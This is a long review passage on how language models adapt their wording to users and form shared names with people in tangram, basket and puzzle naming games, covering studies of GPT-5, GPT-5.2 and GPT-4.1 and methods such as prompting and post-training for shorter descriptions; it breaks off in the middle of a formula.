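A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it can adapt its wording only through the text in its context window. Suppose a model reporting on a museum would normally write "visitor numbers" 80% of the time and "footfall" 5% of the time. Once the analyst's message contains "footfall", the same weights might give that word a probability of 60%. In a new conversation without her message, the probability would return to 5%. The model can pick up a sentence structure, a spelling or a habit of writing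 short replies in the same way.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) suggest in *Do language models accommodate their users?* that models' tendency to match a user's style comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast number of documents. Most documents have one author and keep to one style, so a model predicts better if it continues in the style it has been given.

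Blevins and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which two GPT-4o agents talked only to each other and their grammar also became more similar. Neither agent's weights changed, so the growing text of the conversation must have caused this. The experiment doesn't show how either agent would have adapted to a person.

Blevins and colleagues compared models with people directly by having a model replace one speaker in existing conversations. The model read at least the first five turns, then wrote that speaker's next turn and later ones, so they could compare each of its replies with a human reply to the same conversation. They tested sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion weights. Eight had only been pretrained, and the other eight were the same models after instruction tuning, further training that makes a model answer requests like an assistant. The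 conversations came from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews.

The table shows in how many of the 48 combinations (16 models × 3 collections) the model's replies matched the previous turn significantly more than the alternative did.

| What the replies had in common with the previous turn | More than a random reply | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 | 30 |
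| Words in general | 41 | 38 |
| Names | 48 | 17 |
| Function words | 44 | 5 to 27, depending on the kind |

Models nearly always adapt to the conversation, often more than a person would. Instruction tuning generally reduced this adaptation and brought models closer to people, except that tuned models repeated names more than people did. Larger models adapted slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

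Some of the apparent copying is a side effect of which words a model favours. In one dialogue, a customer said "I will take ten", and a person replied by offering to add "some baby's breath", a filler flower. The largest pretrained Llama model asked whether the customer wanted them delivered. The model's reply counts as the better match for quantifiers, the class of words that includes "some", because neither the customer nor the model used one. This model used quantifiers less than people did, regardless of what the other speaker had said, so it matched speakers who didn't use them.

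Tuned Gemma models, by contrast, matched their partners' use of conjunctions less closely than people did, because they used words such as "and" too often. They also matched articles and impersonal pronouns less closely. In the radio interviews, models often repeated fewer words and names than people did but matched the length of the previous turn more closely. Matching length imitates an interview poorly, because short questions usually get long answers.

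How much models adjust their wording also depends on who the partner is. *Aligning to Adults Is Easy, Aligning to Children Is Hard* (French, D'Mello and von der Wense, 2024) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Llama 2. The models wrote replies to 10,000 excerpts from telephone conversations between adults and 10,000 from conversations between parents and children aged two to three and a half. The researchers asked for replies about as long as the real ones, because the models otherwise wrote too much. The table shows how much the words of each reply overlapped with the turn before it, from 0 (none) to 1. The figures in brackets show the overlap when the researchers paired replies with conversations at random.

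| Who replied | To an adult | To a child |
|---|---|---|
| The real adult or parent | 0.170 (0.117) | 0.278 (0.069) |
| ChatGPT | 0.151 (0.117) | 0.190 (0.071) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.207 (0.130) | 0.227 (0.073) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.213 (0.130) | 0.251 (0.075) |

French and colleagues describe ChatGPT's alignment with adults as roughly human. Its alignment in grammar almost exactly matched people's, but its repetition of words above chance was about a third lower (0.034, compared with 0.053 for people). Both versions of Llama 2 repeated more than people did.

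In conversations with children, all three models repeated less than the parents did. Parents of young children repeat a great deal, and how much they repeat predicts how well the child's language develops. The models also had more trouble following these conversations, which jump from topic to topic.

More copying did not mean better replies. French and colleagues rated a sample of the replies to adults from 1 (makes minimal sense) to 5 (ideal). ChatGPT averaged 4.37, while both versions of Llama 2 scored below 3.5. Llama 2 often wrote things like "Uh-huh" or repeated the previous turn, which raises its alignment score without adding anything to the conversation.

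### Using the same words and checking what they mean

In Clark and Brennan's account, a listener's "uh huh" is evidence of understanding, but Llama 2 may produce one only because it is likely at that point in a telephone conversation. People can also mean different things by the same words, as the maze players did with "two along", but they can find out by asking. How often models check for such differences is a separate question from how closely they match a user's style.

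*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) compared how often people and language models use grounding acts, such as asking what the other person meant, acknowledging what they said, or following up on it. Shaikh and colleagues took recorded conversations between people, including lessons and emotional support sessions, and had models write the next turn at many points. The models' turns were on average about three-quarters less likely than the human turns to contain a grounding act. The models tended to carry on as though both sides already understood each other. Training on people's preferences between replies, a standard step in making an assistant, reduced grounding acts further, likely because someone comparing two replies to a single message will usually prefer an answer over a question.

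In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues analyzed records of people using AI assistants, including the WildChat dataset. The assistants were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding problems also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

An assistant doesn't always need to ask for clarification as often as a person would. A user can correct a wrong answer to a simple request in seconds, and a question before every reply would be tiresome. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the right amount of checking depends on the purpose. Failing to ask does more harm when the user can't easily see the mistake, as when the museum's analyst and her assistant mean different weeks by "summer".

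The WildChat conversations involve the same old models that Blevins studied, so these rates may make current models look worse than they are. A late 2025 study by Scheinberg and colleagues gives indirect evidence about a newer model. They counted how often a student made a grammatical mistake, the partner then used the correct form, and the student later got it right. This happened 38 times with classmates and 27 times with the AI, with no reliable difference per student. However, a partner can use a correct form without noticing the mistake, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the AI checked what students meant. The researchers describe negotiation of repairs as largely absent from the AI conversations, which had a third as many turns and therefore fewer opportunities for it.

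In WildChat, ChatGPT matched its partner's wording more than people do, which is the process Pickering and Garrod emphasise, but did less to establish mutual understanding, which Clark emphasises. When people use similar wording, they usually have at least some ability to notice and raise a misunderstanding. A user accustomed to this may take an assistant's familiar wording as a sign that it has understood her.

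### Whether models should adapt to their users

Ostrand and Berger (2024), in *Humans Linguistically Align to their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too*, argue that language models should adapt their wording more to their users. They cite studies of earlier chatbots and spoken dialogue systems in which users found a system more competent and less tiring to use when it matched their language. They also raise the issue of fairness, since someone who writes in short, simple sentences with many mistakes may not be fluent in the language, and would get little use from a reply about an "astringent tisane" after asking about tea.

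Their claim that models do not adapt to individual users seems to conflict with the evidence from WildChat, but they mean a slower kind of adaptation. They want a model to build up a profile of a user's language and gradually move toward it, without blindly copying the latest message. A user's vocabulary over several weeks is a better guide to what she can understand than one hurried sentence.

Knoeferle and colleagues add that older adults have more difficulty with unfamiliar words and accents, so they might benefit especially from a system that adapts. But they also consider the effect of users adapting to models. A model's style is a kind of average over enormous amounts of text, so if millions of people gradually adopt it, they may lose some of the variety that comes from their age, background or other languages.

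Blevins's results only partly address this worry. People adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, and many of them are adapting to the same partner. But ChatGPT adapts to them more than they adapt to it, which should preserve some variety. Scores for single replies can't show whether people keep any of ChatGPT's habits when they talk to someone else.

The more immediate risk is misplaced trust. Ostrand and Berger list as a benefit that users believe a chatbot gives more accurate answers when it matches their language, but this belief is a reason for caution if the answers are no more accurate. Blevins and colleagues warn that human-like adaptation will probably lead people to trust models even for tasks at which the models are unreliable. Ostrand and Berger accept that too much adaptation could cause over-reliance, and that a detailed profile of someone's language threatens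 privacy and could help a fraudster or advertiser manipulate that person.

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating two kinds of adaptation. The benefits that Ostrand and Berger cite come from matching how users talk, while the echo chambers that Knoeferle and colleagues fear come mainly from matching what users think. A model could in principle use a person's vocabulary while telling her that she is wrong. Whether models do keep the two separate has to be tested, and there is evidence that some agree with users more as stored history grows (see "What carries over from one session to the next").

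Knoeferle and colleagues propose letting users choose whether an assistant adapts its wording to theirs. A student of German might sometimes want a teacher that keeps to correct German whatever she says, and at other times a conversation partner that talks as she does. Users could also choose whether the assistant supports or challenges their opinions. Such choices would work best for differences that users can notice, such as formality or difficult words, because few people would notice that an assistant had picked up their use of negation.

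## Naming games between people and AI models

Pairs of people who play the tangram game settle on short names for the figures, but a model that repeats a word from the last message hasn't necessarily adopted it as a name. Three studies published in 2026 had people and AI models do repeated tasks of this kind, using models that accept both images and text.

A year earlier, models had done badly at such games even with each other. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, Zhao and Conwell (2025) had pairs of AI agents play six rounds, using five models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, while human pairs had improved from 78% to 96%. The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, so poor descriptions alone don't explain the low accuracy.

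### Tangrams with GPT-5

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Cameron Jones and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Both partners saw a grid of ten tangrams. On each turn, the director described one figure in a single typed message and the matcher picked a figure. The matcher couldn't ask questions, but both partners then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice. They swapped roles after every turn and played 50 turns, in five blocks that each covered all ten figures.

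Jones and colleagues did not tell the 109 participants, all undergraduates, whether their partner was a person, and made those paired with GPT-5 wait as though the system were looking for another player. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus directions for formatting its answers.

| | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
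|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

The human pairs behaved much as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs had. The pairs of models were much less accurate than the human pairs at first, but they reached 86% accuracy in the second block and ended up more accurate than the human pairs. Their descriptions hardly got shorter, though. The mixed pairs also improved, but after 50 turns they were still less accurate than the human pairs had been in their first ten.

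People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into those that named something the figure resembled ("the ice skater"), those that listed shapes, and those that did both. The first kind made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs, 24% in mixed pairs and 5% in pairs of models.

The pairs of GPT-5 copies started poorly and improved only after seeing some results, so they must have been using the history of the game. If they had understood each other just because they were the same program, they would have scored well immediately. Jones and colleagues call this genuine convention formation, but a simpler process might be enough to explain it. Earlier turns stay in the context window, so a matcher that receives a long description it has seen before can find the earlier turn and pick the figure that was correct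 then, even if the description fits the figure badly. A person can't easily do this with a 56-word description of triangles.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) uses a pseudo-pair baseline to test whether the wording that pairs of models use depends on their shared history (see "Why AI models keep describing at length, and what changes it").

### Two measures of reuse

To find out whether a pair kept its words for a figure, Jones and colleagues compared each description with the pair's description of the same figure in the previous block. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that appear in both descriptions divided by the number that appear in either. If *A* is the set of words in the earlier description and *B* the set in the later one,

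J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the basket experiment described below, Peter Zeng and colleagues instead measured how much of the new description came from the old one:

R = |A ∩ B| / |B|

They left out function words such as "the" and counted a repeated word each time it occurred.

Suppose a director says "leaping dancer, diamond head" in one block and "leaping dancer" in the next. The two descriptions share two words out of four distinct words in total, so J is 2/4, or 0.5. Both words in the second description also appear in the first, so R is 2/2, or 1.

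| Earlier description | Later description | J | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaping dancer, diamond head | leaping dancer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| leaping dancer | leaping dancer, diamond head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| leaping dancer, diamond head | leaping dancer, diamond head | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Jaccard similarity is the same whether a pair drops two words or adds them. The share of reused words is high when a pair drops words, but it is just as high when a pair keeps repeating the full description. Both measures therefore need to be read together with the length of the descriptions.

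In the tangram game, Jaccard similarity rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs and from about 0.23 to 0.30 in mixed pairs. By the last block, pairs of models scored about twice as high as human pairs, but this doesn't mean that their agreement was firmer. Shortening a description lowers the score, even though it is the best sign that two people have settled on a name. If someone cuts a description from 20 different words to six and takes all six from the old one, the similarity is only 6/20, or 0.3. GPT-5 repeated long descriptions, which doesn't lower the score. Shortening explains less of the mixed pairs' low score, because they were still writing about 30 words at the end.

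The two measures usually agree. Zeng and colleagues computed both for their data and found a correlation of 0.87. But neither measure shows which partner introduced a word.

### Telling GPT-5 to write like a person

Mixed pairs might have failed only because GPT-5 wrote long, geometric descriptions that people found hard to use. Jones and colleagues therefore ran the game again with 142 new participants. Some played with another person, some with GPT-5 as before, and some with GPT-5 under a "humanlike" prompt, which told it to describe figures by what they resembled, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. In a typical sequence, GPT-5 began with "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and by the fifth block wrote only "leaping dancer".

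The prompt changed the style as intended. Messages in these mixed pairs were about as short as those between people, and 53% of descriptions now relied on a resemblance. Participants also rated their partner as more helpful and more adaptable. At the end, 59% of participants paired with the humanlike GPT-5 said they thought they had played with a person, compared with 12% of those paired with ordinary GPT-5 and 84% of those paired with real people.

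Communication improved much less. Accuracy was slightly better than with the ordinary prompt (*p* = 0.04) but still well below that of human pairs. The overlap between successive descriptions did not rise reliably and also remained lower than in human pairs. However, two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were accurate, consistent and brief.

This is good evidence that length was not the main problem. But the comparison with the model pairs is less fair than it looks, because Jones and colleagues had adjusted the prompt until games between two copies of GPT-5 went the way they wanted, and had made no such adjustments using games with people.

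### Baskets with GPT-5.2

The matcher in the tangram game could not ask "which one?", so the game left out most of what Clark means by grounding. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners chat freely. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The matcher had the same 12 pictures mixed with six others, and had to pick out the 12 and put them in the director's order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and the partners kept the same roles. The human participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, recruited online, who knew that their partner might be an AI but not whether it was.

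Because the roles were fixed, Zeng and colleagues could separate the effect of having a model as director from the effect of having one as matcher. The last two columns of the table give the slope of a straight line fitted to the four rounds.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Change in accuracy per round (percentage points) | Change in descriptive words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
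| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) | −32.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | −1.8 (not significant) |

Only the pairs of people improved. By the third round, one pair had agreed to call a basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped come up with. This pair finished the whole game in 28 minutes with two mistakes, both in the first round. Another pair, who had trouble telling two similar baskets apart, later called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time", which doesn't describe the basket and would mean nothing to anyone who hadn't been there.

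When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started low and stayed low, although these pairs used more words and turns than any others. Human matchers usually answered "done" or "got it". GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description and ask for confirmation, even when there was no doubt, and it sometimes placed the wrong basket even after a correction.

The steepest fall came when GPT-5.2 directed a person, at 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points between the first round and the last. The descriptions in these pairs became shorter at about the same rate as in human pairs, mostly between the first two rounds, so shorter descriptions don't necessarily mean that partners have agreed on anything. The share of reused words also fell in the third and fourth rounds, as GPT-5.2 added new details that the matcher didn't need.

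One of these pairs struggled with the same two baskets the human pair had "worked hard on". In the first two rounds, the matcher asked about the width of a band, whether it was at the top and whether it had a zigzag pattern, and eventually placed the basket correctly. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a different basket, one with a cat's head. In the fourth, it described a basket that was already in position. When the matcher pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied as if that resolved the problem. Zeng and colleagues report that other matchers also began by asking questions, and seemed to give up once they realised the answers didn't help. On a five-point scale for how much the collaboration had improved, matchers gave human directors an average of 4.88 and GPT-5.2 an average of 2.12.

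Part of this decline occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, which has little to do with naming. A matcher who understands such a description perfectly will still put the right basket in the wrong place, and this is scored as an error. The reason a partner is unreliable makes no difference to someone trying to get work done, but the score doesn't distinguish these ordering mistakes from cases where people and GPT-5.2 failed to understand each other's descriptions.

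The set-up may also have made GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. It could read the earlier conversation but could no longer see the earlier pictures, so it had the old names without the baskets they referred to. One line of its instructions described the baskets in earlier feedback as "DIFFERENT baskets", although another line explained that only the order had changed. To get quick replies, Zeng and colleagues had also turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning before it answered. When they later turned it on for a few games between two copies of GPT-5.2, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), researchers from both teams kept the earlier pictures in the context window, and pairs of models were highly accurate overall. The decline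 among pairs of models therefore probably reflects the original set-up more than a general inability. The later study didn't include games between people and models, so it is still unclear how much of the steeper fall in those games has the same cause.

### A puzzle with GPT-4.1

In the third study, Poelitz and colleagues had pairs build patterns from pieces. A "helper" saw a target pattern of four pieces and told a "worker", who had 24 pieces to choose from, which ones to use and where to put them. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more that reused the same pieces in new arrangements. The 40 participants, all in the UK, played with GPT-4.1, half as helpers and half as workers. The helper could see a picture of the worker's progress in half the pairs and had only the worker's messages in the rest.

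Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the work, as in earlier experiments with people. They did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, even though only a few of the 24 pieces ever mattered and both partners could have learned which ones.

The partners also did not build up a common vocabulary. The vast majority of the phrases for pieces came only from GPT-4.1. The partners shared few phrases, and the number fell over the puzzles. GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard".

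In this study, pairs without a shared view asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings less often than pairs with one, although people who can't see each other's work usually check more. In one logged exchange that may help explain this, a worker without a shared view asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking the worker to describe the board. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stop asking when their questions don't help. The basket matchers seem to have stopped for the same reason.

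Corrections didn't always last either. One helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same piece in the next puzzle.

The study had no human pairs, so Poelitz and colleagues could compare GPT-4.1 only with published results from other experiments, most of which used speech. They found no learning, but with ten people in each combination of role and view, they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

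### Whose terms survive

The clearest shared convention in the puzzle study was referring to pieces by the numbers the software used for them. GPT-4.1 had to include a piece's number in the command to move it, and it began to mention these numbers in its messages. People couldn't see the numbers on the pieces, but some started using them too, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". Some asked GPT-4.1 for a list of pieces and their numbers, while others remembered them.

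The numbers saved typing and unambiguously identified the piece the helper meant. But the person had to learn an arbitrary code and had no less to read, because GPT-4.1 kept adding full descriptions. It is hard to call this least collaborative effort, because one partner did all the adapting. Years earlier, Branigan and colleagues found a similar pattern in which people reused a computer's words, apparently to be sure that it would understand them.

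Something similar happened with a rabbit-shaped basket, which the human director first identified as the rabbit looking into the camera. GPT-5.2, as matcher, kept asking whether it was the one with little feet. By the third round the director had added the feet to the description, and in the fourth called it "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed this as the rabbit with red eyes and little feet, restoring a detail the director had just dropped. In the tangram game, too, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt.

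These cases differ from the records of everyday use, in which ChatGPT adapted to its users more than they adapted to it, because the researchers measured adaptation differently. Blevins scored each reply against the message before it, and GPT-5.2 would do well on that measure because it repeated nearly everything the director wrote. A naming game measures whether the partner's phrase replaces a longer name for an item when the item comes up again several minutes later, which may never happen even if the model echoes the user in every reply.

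An experiment with larger groups gives more evidence that people can do most of the adapting. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 with between 0 and 18 AI agents, all running on Qwen2.5-VL. For 40 rounds, randomly paired members each described the same tangram, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. In the group with three agents, the agents appeared to move toward the people's wording more than the people moved toward theirs, though the difference wasn't reliable with so few agents. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved further toward the agents' initial wording than the agents moved toward the people's.

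The group with three agents ended up describing the figure as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents described it in terms of triangles and squares, and its six people agreed less with the final description. Except in the group with 18 agents, people reported being less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity to each other. The agents started with nearly the same wording and changed it little, so a person who met several of them kept receiving the same suggestion.

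That mechanism works only in a group, so it doesn't explain why one person would adopt one model's terms. The game also rewarded similar wording for its own sake, so people lost nothing by copying a description they thought was poor. The comparisons appear to use only one group for each number of agents, so a few unusual people could have changed the pattern.

### Why mixed pairs do worse

Jones and colleagues think that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. On this view, the ability to settle on names is a property of the pair, not of either partner alone. This would explain why two people or two copies of GPT-5 succeed, while a person paired with GPT-5 does badly. Zeng and colleagues found some further evidence in games between different models. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% accuracy, whichever model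 directed. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 25% in the first round to 8% in the last. When Claude directed, it rose from 33% to 63%. All of these pairs finished with lower accuracy than GPT-5.2 paired with itself, though Zeng and colleagues ran each combination at most twice.

GPT-5's use of shapes rather than resemblances can't fully explain why it and people had trouble understanding each other. With the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 used resemblances nearly as often as people do, but each still often picked the wrong figure from the other's description. GPT-5 may have found different resemblances from the ones people notice, or it may have been bad at perceiving tangrams. Poor perception would fit the starting accuracy of around 55% in every kind of pair that included GPT-5. Two copies of GPT-5 could then make up for it by looking up old descriptions, while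 a person needs a description that suits the figure. Showing GPT-5's descriptions to people who hadn't played could help tell these possibilities apart. If they usually found the figure, the descriptions would be good enough, and the problem would be how GPT-5 interprets what people write.

This explanation also fits the baskets less well, because the pairs in which GPT-5.2 directed a person began with descriptions that worked and then got worse. In the first round, the people in these pairs placed 85% of the baskets correctly, slightly more than people with a human director.

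Another possibility is that models don't treat a description's success as a reason to keep it. In the tangram game, directors usually reused more words after the matcher had found the figure than after a mistake, and the only exception was GPT-5 when it directed a person. Changing a successful description could mislead the matcher, who may look for a different object after reading a new detail. Metzing and Brennan's listeners were similarly slower when a partner changed the name of an object.

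But GPT-5 was able to keep successful wording, since it did so when it directed another copy of itself. With the humanlike prompt, it also did so with people, yet the mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people. Failing to build on success can therefore be only part of the explanation. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, either.

People may also contribute to the problem by writing too much. They sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and in the basket game a person directing GPT-5.2 used about 100 more descriptive words per round than a person directing another person. Long messages give partners less chance to settle on a short name. However, people also explain more when their partner keeps choosing the wrong thing, so the length could be a result of the failure. Long messages also seem unlikely to be the main cause because accuracy was still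 low with the humanlike prompt, when messages were short and most participants believed they were writing to a person.

Of these explanations, a difference in how people and GPT-5 interpret the figures accounts for most of the tangram results, if that difference can include GPT-5 perceiving the figures poorly. The basket results suggest a more ordinary weakness, that GPT-5.2 lost track of which basket it was supposed to describe.

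### Newer models and longer histories

Each of the three studies paired people with a single OpenAI model, and the most recent of these, GPT-5.2, is now out of date. Zeng and colleagues' later paper tested GPT-5.5, but only with another copy of itself. Accuracy in games between models rose quickly, from at most 30% in the 2025 tangram study to 99% with GPT-5, so the figures for mixed pairs may also change. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2026) reports that models trained for both accuracy and brevity learned to communicate more briefly and successfully with people, as the next section describes.

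In all three studies, people identified pictures using typed messages in English. Language models are trained on much more text than tangrams, so an analyst and an AI assistant might agree on a name for a kind of report more easily than on a name for a tangram. Each experiment also lasted a single session, about an hour for the baskets and half an hour for the puzzles. Participants therefore could not get used to a model's habits over weeks, and the models never had to recall a name from an earlier conversation.

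## Why AI models keep describing at length, and what changes it

In the tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 kept repeating long descriptions instead of shortening them. They may have settled on these descriptions together, but because they have the same weights, each might have written much the same thing to any partner.

### Taking away the shared history

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Po-Ya Angela Wang and colleagues test this by comparing real partners with invented ones. Their human data are recordings of 42 pairs playing a spoken tangram game. One player sees a board of 20 coloured pieces with one highlighted, and describes that piece until the other player picks it out. A correct choice adds a point and swaps the roles, and a wrong one subtracts two points. Wang and colleagues also had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play the same game in writing, with all earlier messages and pictures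 still in the context window.

GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds and people in nearly all of them, but only people became much briefer. When a piece came up for the second time, people's descriptions fell from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5's fell from 72 to 69.

Wang and colleagues built the invented pairs, or pseudo-pairs, in four steps:

1. They took a round from one real pair, A.
2. They searched another pair, B, for a round about the same figure at almost the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
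3. They treated the matched rounds as one round played by an invented pair, and did the same for A's other rounds.
4. They measured how much wording the invented partners had in common, and compared the result with real pairs.

The two players in an invented pair have both dealt with the figure before, but not together. If one human pair has come to call a figure "the batman", a player from another pair has no particular reason to use that name.

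The researchers measured shared wording by counting the turns that contained at least one expression used by both partners. They treated near-equivalents such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same expression.

| | Real pairs | Pseudo-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 1 turn in 5 | very few turns |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% of turns | 98.2% of turns |

People's shared names depended heavily on having played together. Only 8 of the 21 human pseudo-pairs had any expression in common. The pseudo-pairs had far fewer rounds than the real pairs (about 10, compared with 78), which gave them fewer chances to use the same phrase. But real partners shared more wording even in the first 30 rounds, so the difference in length probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

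For GPT-5, the result shows that overlapping wording is not evidence of an agreement between partners, but it doesn't rule out an effect of their history. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of the same figure will almost always have some phrase in common. With the score already at 98%, the measure could not detect anything that history might add. When Wang and colleagues instead counted how much shared wording each round contained, real pairs of models had slightly more than pseudo-pairs in the middle of the game.

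History did make the copies of GPT-5 more accurate in the study by Jones and colleagues. The two studies are compatible if earlier rounds help GPT-5 recognise a description but hardly affect how it writes one.

The model sessions were also short because each ended as soon as a player gave away the label that identified a piece on the screen. A piece came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. People had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, so the difference appears even early in a game, but GPT-5 might have settled on names in longer sessions. The study also didn't penalize long messages or pair people with models.

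### Asking for brevity

Jones and colleagues point out that a model, unlike a person, saves no effort by being brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, by Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues, cites evidence that training on people's preferences between replies also makes a model's replies longer.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for shorter descriptions. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested increasingly specific instructions on five models. Each model described photographs to a GPT-4 listener over six rounds, with four similar photographs in each game.

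| Instructions | What the stronger models did |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | Wrote longer messages as the game went on |
| The rules, and a request to say no more than the partner needs | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote shorter messages but kept introducing new words |
| The rules, and an order to keep shortening messages | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote shorter messages but kept introducing new words |
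| The rules, and orders to keep shortening messages and to reuse earlier words | The same three models wrote shorter messages and settled on stable wording |

New words undo much of the benefit of a shorter message, because the listener has to work out what they refer to. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the rounds much as people do, so it could follow the names that human speakers had shortened, even though it didn't shorten its own without being prompted.

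Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have behaved similarly. Jones and colleagues found that pairs of models could be brief and accurate under a detailed "humanlike" prompt, while in the first basket study, pairs stayed wordy and became less accurate. To find out why the results differed, Zeng and colleagues, a group drawn from both teams, ran 40 sessions in which two copies of GPT-5.2 or two of GPT-5.5 played five rounds with the baskets under one of two prompts.

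The general prompt told the director to "be concise but informative" and to favour short turns. The explicit prompt required descriptions to be "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", with just one or two words in later rounds. It also told the director that its partner had to wait half a second for every character.

Under the general prompt, both models kept describing the baskets at length. GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the game. The explicit prompt cut word counts by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used only 33 words to name all 12 baskets, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and introduced no new words. Its accuracy in that round was 97.5%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.2. Some mistakes came from stable labels that fit more than one basket, such as "dark round basket".

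Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could use short names but didn't infer from a general principle that they should. However, along with the order to shorten, the explicit prompt added instructions to write casually, pass for a human, and format answers differently. In an earlier experiment, Hua and Artzi added the orders to shorten and to reuse words one at a time, and each changed what the stronger models did.

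Accuracy was high under both prompts, unlike in the first basket study. The pictures kept from earlier rounds may explain part of the difference, but Zeng and colleagues also made other changes, such as showing the matcher its half-finished arrangement as a picture instead of as text. They ran no sessions without the old pictures, so the size of the pictures' effect is unknown.

Zeng and colleagues warn that shortening a name too early may hurt partners who see the object differently, which is less of a risk between two copies of one model. This would fit GPT-5's poor results with people under the humanlike prompt.

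### Training for short names

Each task needs its own instruction, and the one that worked best for Hua and Artzi made sense only in a naming game. Training could instead make a model shorten names wherever doing so is useful.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from television scripts, where characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later use a shorter one. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to prefer the long phrase for the first mention and the shorter one for a later mention. They included first mentions so that the models would not start using shorthand before anyone could understand it.

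A further test of the models used a game with words instead of pictures. The speaker had to get a listener to pick "dustpan", for example, without saying "dustpan" or "pan". Over six rounds, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter and Llama's 14% shorter, and the listener became more accurate. The untrained versions didn't improve in this way. But the listener was GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would understand the shortened messages.

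Human speakers in the same game ended with messages of about 17 characters, compared with 31 for Gemma. This comparison leaves out the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think some of them misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that some people stayed wordy and kept varying their descriptions, so shortening is common in people but not universal.

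Vaduguru and colleagues used no examples of people shortening names. They had a speaker model and a listener model play repeated naming games, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked. At each turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener made a guess from each. Suppose the target is one of four photographs of dogs:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
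|---|---|---|
| brown dog lying on the red sofa | 7 | right |
| brown dog on sofa | 4 | right |
| the dog that looks tired | 5 | wrong |
| dog on sofa | 3 | wrong |

Let V be the set of descriptions and |u| the number of words in description u. The method first selects

u* = the shortest u in V that led to a right guess

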